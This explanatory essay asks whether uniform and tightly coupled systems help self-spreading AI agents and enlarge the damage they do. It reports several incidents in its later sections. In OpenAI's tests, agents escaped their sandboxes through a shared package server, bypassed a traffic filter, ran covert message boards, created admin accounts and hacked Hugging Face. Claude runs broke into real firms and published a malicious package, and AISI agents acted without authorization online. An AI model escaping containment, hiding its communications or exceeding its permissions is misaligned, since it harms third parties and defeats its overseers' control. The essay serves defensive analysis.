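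threshold = n × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − c))^(1/β)

In the paper's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. The critical success rate is 20%, so this population would shrink, and the laboratory might conclude that the model is safe. But with a collaboration gain of 0.035, the success rate reaches 20% at 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A population of 500 would grow, even though no agent had become more capable.

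The exact figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, because small changes to the inputs move it a long way. With a gain of 0.035, doubling the number of agents reduces the failure rate only from 90% to about 88%. It takes nearly five doublings to reach 80%, and another five and a half to reach 70%. The table changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
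| Critical value of 0.30 instead of 0.20 | About 21,000 |
| Sixteen agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | About 90 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.025 instead of 0.035 | About 1,800 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.069 instead of 0.035 | About 88 |

Nobody has measured these quantities for agents that are trying to increase their numbers. The gains of 0.025 and 0.069 are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka estimated from OpenAI's results on a test of writing working exploits for known flaws. Each estimate comes from only three group sizes, the largest with 16 agents, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating to larger groups. They also say their model doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

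In the model, the agents never run short of computers, stolen passwords or other agents to recruit. Defenders also remove the same fraction of the agents whether there are few or many, although a large population would probably be easier to notice. Both assumptions make growth look easier than it would be.

Crawley and Tanaka also relax their assumption about teamwork. If a shared communication channel limits how much useful work the agents can do together, the threshold rises to about 550, and no population can grow if collaboration adds too little. If agents in large groups interfere with each other, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

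The assumption that matters most for uniformity is that a success adds agents in proportion to the number already there. Crawley and Tanaka say this would fit a shared access gate, where one breakthrough lets every agent set up new ones. That is plausible when thousands of machines have the same flaw, but less so on a mixed network, where a breakthrough might give access to only a few machines.

Suppose that each success adds 50 agents regardless of the population's size, and the other numbers stay the same. A population of 16 agents would then gain an average of five per round and lose fewer than two. It would grow until losses matched additions at about 74 agents, then persist near that size, like rats on a small island, instead of growing explosively.

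Even with a shared flaw, uniformity could help either side, since it could raise both κ and μ by making break-ins and searches easier to repeat. If it doubled both, the critical value would stay at 0.20. If it doubled only κ, the critical value would fall to 0.10, and the original 16 agents would already be at the threshold. If it doubled only μ, the critical value would rise to 0.40, and the threshold would be about 1.7 million agents. So we can't use the model to tell whether uniform software makes it easier for agents to persist until somebody measures how uniformity affects κ and μ.

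Agents that recruit other agents have another advantage, because a recruit such as a company's assistant already has a computer to run on, and the company pays the bills. Crawley and Tanaka count an existing AI system as an addition if it joins in and can help to add more. If many assistants share a base model, one message might recruit many of them, but their owners could also switch them all off once they knew what to look for.

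Crawley and Tanaka want AI companies to test gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments and re-estimate the threshold for each new generation of models. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of only up to 16. Although mathematics and hacking are different tasks, the gap in group size is large enough to justify the tests.

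### The same agents on different networks

Researchers could settle much of this by releasing the same agents on uniform and mixed networks, with and without defenders. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network, which others could use as a starting point.

The experiment would need a separate uniform network for each platform. If it used only a Linux network and the agents did well, nobody could tell whether they succeeded because the machines were identical or because the model is good at attacking Linux. In the toy calculation, the three uniform networks have R values of 1.5, 1.25 and 1, which average 1.25, the same as the R of the mixed network. If agents in the experiment did better on average on the uniform networks than on the mixed one, they were probably reusing what they had learned.

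The researchers would give every network the same number of machines and similarly serious flaws, and leave some machines with no known flaw. The defenders would have the same staff, software and budget each time. The researchers would count infected machines. They would also record how many new agents each success added and how quickly the defenders removed them, two quantities missing from Crawley and Tanaka's model. Some runs would start with 16 agents and others with several hundred, to show whether small populations die out where large ones survive.

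Fifteen runs on each network might be enough to find a large effect. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, 20.4 ± 3.2 machines had working copies. If 3.2 is the standard deviation between runs, 15 runs on each of two networks would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three or four machines out of 33. In further runs, researchers could put AI assistants on the networks, some sharing a base model and others using different ones, and test whether a message that takes over one assistant also takes over the rest.

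## Do shared and tightly coupled systems make the damage larger?

Those experiments would count the machines an attacker can enter, but the damage also depends on what else stops when those machines stop. If every department in a company needs the same login server, for example, losing that server disrupts them all. Islands may be no easier to enter than mainlands and still lose more species when a predator arrives. Similarly, tightly coupled systems could be no easier to break into than other systems but suffer more damage when an attacker gets in.

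### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where small faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen. Some water pumps stopped, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel made the valve appear closed, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

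Perrow thought accidents like this happen only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers and operators don't expect. In a tightly coupled one, they have no time to work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in the chemistry timetable can be fixed a few days later. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that it will eventually have a serious accident however careful its staff are. He wanted people to redesign such technologies or, if they couldn't, give them up.

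He also distrusted the obvious remedy of adding safety devices, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organizations that run dangerous systems for years without a catastrophe, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work counts against fatalism, but it can't refute Perrow, because he never said how often accidents should happen. Either one meltdown every ten years or one every ten thousand would fit his claim that accidents are inevitable. His theory is a reason to look for hidden connections, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much damage they will do.

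### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models part of the problem mathematically. Its example is a power grid and a communication network whose computers control the power stations and depend on them for electricity. The version Nature published in 2010 cites a blackout in Italy in September 2003, when failures passed back and forth between the two networks.

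The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Links join the nodes at random within each network, and every node also depends on one partner in the other network. First, some of A's nodes fail, and their partners in B fail with them. Losing those nodes breaks A into pieces, and only the nodes in the largest piece keep working. When the rest stop, so do their partners in B. That breaks up B, which stops more nodes in A, and so on until a round causes no new failures.

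Suppose that each node has four links on average and 40% of the nodes fail at the start. The break-up of A leaves 53% of the nodes working, the break-up of B leaves 43%, and the next round leaves 39%. The losses slow down for a while but never stop, and in the end nothing works. The table gives the final result for different starting failures in very large networks:

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
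|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The main result is that a single random network holds together as long as each node has, on average, more than one link to a surviving node, while two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.46. With four links per node, the single network breaks into fragments after losing 75% of its nodes, and the pair does so after losing 39%.

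The collapse is also abrupt, which the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats as the sign of interdependence. A single network shrinks gradually towards nothing as it loses nodes. In the pair, initially losing 38% of the nodes leaves 37% working, but losing 39% leaves none. An operator who had seen the system survive many smaller failures would have little warning.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many connections, become a weakness when two networks depend on each other. In a single network, hubs protect against random failures because most failures hit nodes with few connections. In a linked pair, a hub in one network may depend on a barely connected node in the other, and fail when that node does. For example, a company's login server is a hub, and it might depend on a security certificate that one employee has to remember to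 renew.

Real systems are seldom this fragile. In the model, every node depends completely on its partner and nobody repairs anything, whereas a hospital with a generator keeps its computers running when the grid fails. A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks in which only some of the nodes depend on the other network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed in the same year that if enough nodes can work alone, the collapse is gradual instead of sudden. This is a good reason for a hospital to have generators and a paper copy of its drug chart.

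### What connection does for the defenders

The model also leaves out the benefits of connection, such as warnings from other users and patches that protect everyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the incident, points out that the release notes for one new version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities, so customers who installed it got eight fixes at once.

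Coupling can speed up both the failure and the response. Suppose an attack starts with one victim, the number of victims doubles every hour, and defenders stop it after ten hours. It reaches 1,024 victims. If tighter coupling makes the number double every half hour but lets defenders stop the attack after five hours, the total is the same. If defenders still need ten hours, the total is about a million. Real failures show whether attackers or defenders gained more from the coupling.

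### Four failures that spread

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. The shared flaw explains the infections but not all of the damage. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and more than half of those had no infected computers. Some of the uninfected trusts had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution.

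Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, halted most of the spread that day by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. The worm was also a monoculture, which helped the defenders because every copy was built to shut down if that address responded.

NotPetya followed in June. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, got into the update system of an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. Inside each company, the malware spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and with passwords it found on infected machines, so it could also take over patched computers. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

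Nobody found an off switch for NotPetya. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Many of its servers held copies of the records that controlled who could log in to its network, and they kept each other up to date. NotPetya wiped all of these servers except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Like the hospital's second generator, the copies protected Maersk only against random breakdowns. Maersk took about ten days to rebuild, using the copy from Ghana.

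On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. The affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. One insurer estimated that the largest American companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

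CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that hardly helped the computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay running long enough to receive a repair over the connection that had delivered the fault, so somebody had to visit them one at a time. Macs and Linux machines kept working, so here a mixture of operating systems would have saved some of a company's computers. Sending the update to 1% of the machines first would have limited the crash to about 85,000 of them, without anyone having to buy a second operating system. The part that failed was a safety device, which is also relevant to Perrow's argument.

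Spare suppliers can create new connections between the companies that rely on them. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional disaster in 2028 that starts like the internet outages of October and November 2025, with a small bug at a provider that many large services share. Companies' AI agents rush to rent servers elsewhere, and the other providers' agents mistake the flood of requests for an attack and lock customers out. The worry is reasonable, because a spare supplier that would protect one company very well gives much less protection when a thousand companies are counting on it.

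In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that other programmers can reuse. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm looked for that developer's login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. It could spread between computers that had no flaw in common because their owners used the same registry and trusted the packages on it.

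The registry also let defenders act in one place. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained the worm. But another version reached hundreds more packages that November, so deleting the infected code evidently hadn't stopped attackers from getting in again.

### One service for thousands of sandboxes

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented intrusion by AI agents, because the operator, the victim and outside investigators have all described it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have isolated it from the internet and the other agents.

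The sandboxes shared only an Artifactory server, from which agents could fetch software packages. OpenAI says in its technical report that many of its research jobs used the same credential to access it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation organization METR, that this service doesn't hide one user's activity from another. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server, and about 700 joined the attack.

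Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A fault in the test, a shared server and a model trained to keep trying, each manageable separately, combined to produce the kind of accident that Perrow described.

People also had chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the test and to agents leaving each other messages, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package server. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7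 July, but by the next day agents were using another flaw in the same product. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance.

Once on the internet, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They used these and some flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets. Less than 13 hours after taking control of one such machine, they had administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together. Uniformity helped, because agents in separate tests could repeat the same attack on other machines. But the agents gained the most access by using credentials found on one system to get into another, and running a mix of software would not have prevented that.

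The same agents got much less far at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. They broke into an application that one of Modal's customers had left open without a password, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal told OpenAI that the agents had not breached its platform or the barriers between its customers. The agents were after Hugging Face's data and may not have tried very hard to reach Modal's other customers, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the break-in at Modal affected one customer, while at Hugging Face the agents got from one compromised machine into several clusters.

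Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and that the software it distributes was clean. This matters more than the number of machines, because programmers worldwide download what Hugging Face hosts. The agents took private code and data. They also changed one private code repository, but nobody merged or released the change.

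At OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted program in the package server's store with one of their own. Any job that later requested the program could have received and run the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any job did, so timing seems to have limited the harm more than any barrier did.

It isn't fully clear what ended the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last of these came after the security team had cut network access. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish. Hugging Face's defenders helped end the attack, but OpenAI's schedule may also have been part of the reason it stopped.

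The connection between the two companies' systems helped to identify the source of the intrusion. Hugging Face had detected it days before OpenAI understood that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Until then, neither company had known that both were investigating the same incident.

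The investigation also ran into a kind of uniformity that Geer's group never had to consider, in the safety filters of commercial AI models. Hugging Face tried to use these models to analyse the attackers' commands, but the first ones it tried blocked the requests because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Having accounts with several suppliers didn't help, because their products all blocked the same request. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

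In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames OpenAI for connecting such systems to powerful tools and leaving them unsupervised. He is mostly right about the release. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a careless operator doesn't explain how far the agents got after their release, because a criminal with similar agents would have found the same exposed credentials.

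OpenAI's security advice is to use several overlapping, independent controls. Perrow would worry about the extra complexity. The July incident suggests that the independence of the controls matters more than how many there are. OpenAI had sandboxes and a filter on outgoing traffic. The filter stopped an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, but the agent then got around the filter through the package server that all the sandboxes needed.

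### Open doors and short visits

The incident led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

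In the first case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company. Four runs attacked the real company and between them took credentials and reached several hundred rows of its data. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after writing in its recorded reasoning that the target was real. The weaknesses were ordinary, such as poor passwords and pages that anyone could open. Uniform software played no obvious part in either case. The agents got out because the test was misconfigured, and neither the testers nor the victims were watching closely. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

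The second case did depend on something shared. A model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. As with CrowdStrike, the damage came through a security tool. But PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically, and unlike Shai-Hulud, it could not copy itself into other packages. If it had stayed up for a week and downloads had continued at the same rate, it would have reached about 2,500 systems.

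The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, had a similar problem in late July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately turned on the agents' internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused.

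According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, all of the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, but the activity had run from 25 to 28 July, so the quick response did not shorten the time it went unnoticed. The agent's code was only very loosely coupled to the software's users, because a human reviewer came between them and kept the code from reaching them.

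These two disclosures are unusual because they count the runs in which nothing happened. Lonsdale lacked the equivalent records for most introduced plants. Agents broke into systems in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed, and took unauthorized action in 8% of AISI's. AISI gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, among all the runs in which a model could have got online, so the two rates don't show whose agents were more dangerous. Neither rate measures how easily an agent can break into a typical company, because nobody recorded how many of the systems the agents tried to break into kept them out.

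The wider record is even less complete. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, made nine days apart, don't establish a pattern across the industry. The known cases could exaggerate the problem, because both companies found them in tests of hacking ability with safeguards off, where one would expect the worst behaviour. They could also be a small part of it, because other laboratories may not have searched their records and criminals who use agents don't publish reports.

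### What the agents left behind

None of these agents established a population. At OpenAI, their numbers stayed up because the company kept launching more for its tests, so people supplied the additions in Crawley and Tanaka's growth condition. Activity on the message board dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the runs had ended.

But the agents did leave things that later ones could use, a little like the seeds that annual weeds leave in the soil. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents from a different OpenAI model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to give themselves administrator access again. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because they could make new credentials whenever they wanted. Scientific American reports that some of AISI's agents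 also left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

Training may also have preserved the agents' habit of setting up message boards. OpenAI took the first board offline on 5 July. Three days later, other agents set up another by a different method. None of them had used the first board, but their model had trained while agents could use such a board, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised communication.

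OpenAI's staff had to remove what the agents had set up as well as shut the agents down. On 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 package-server repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. They then found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.
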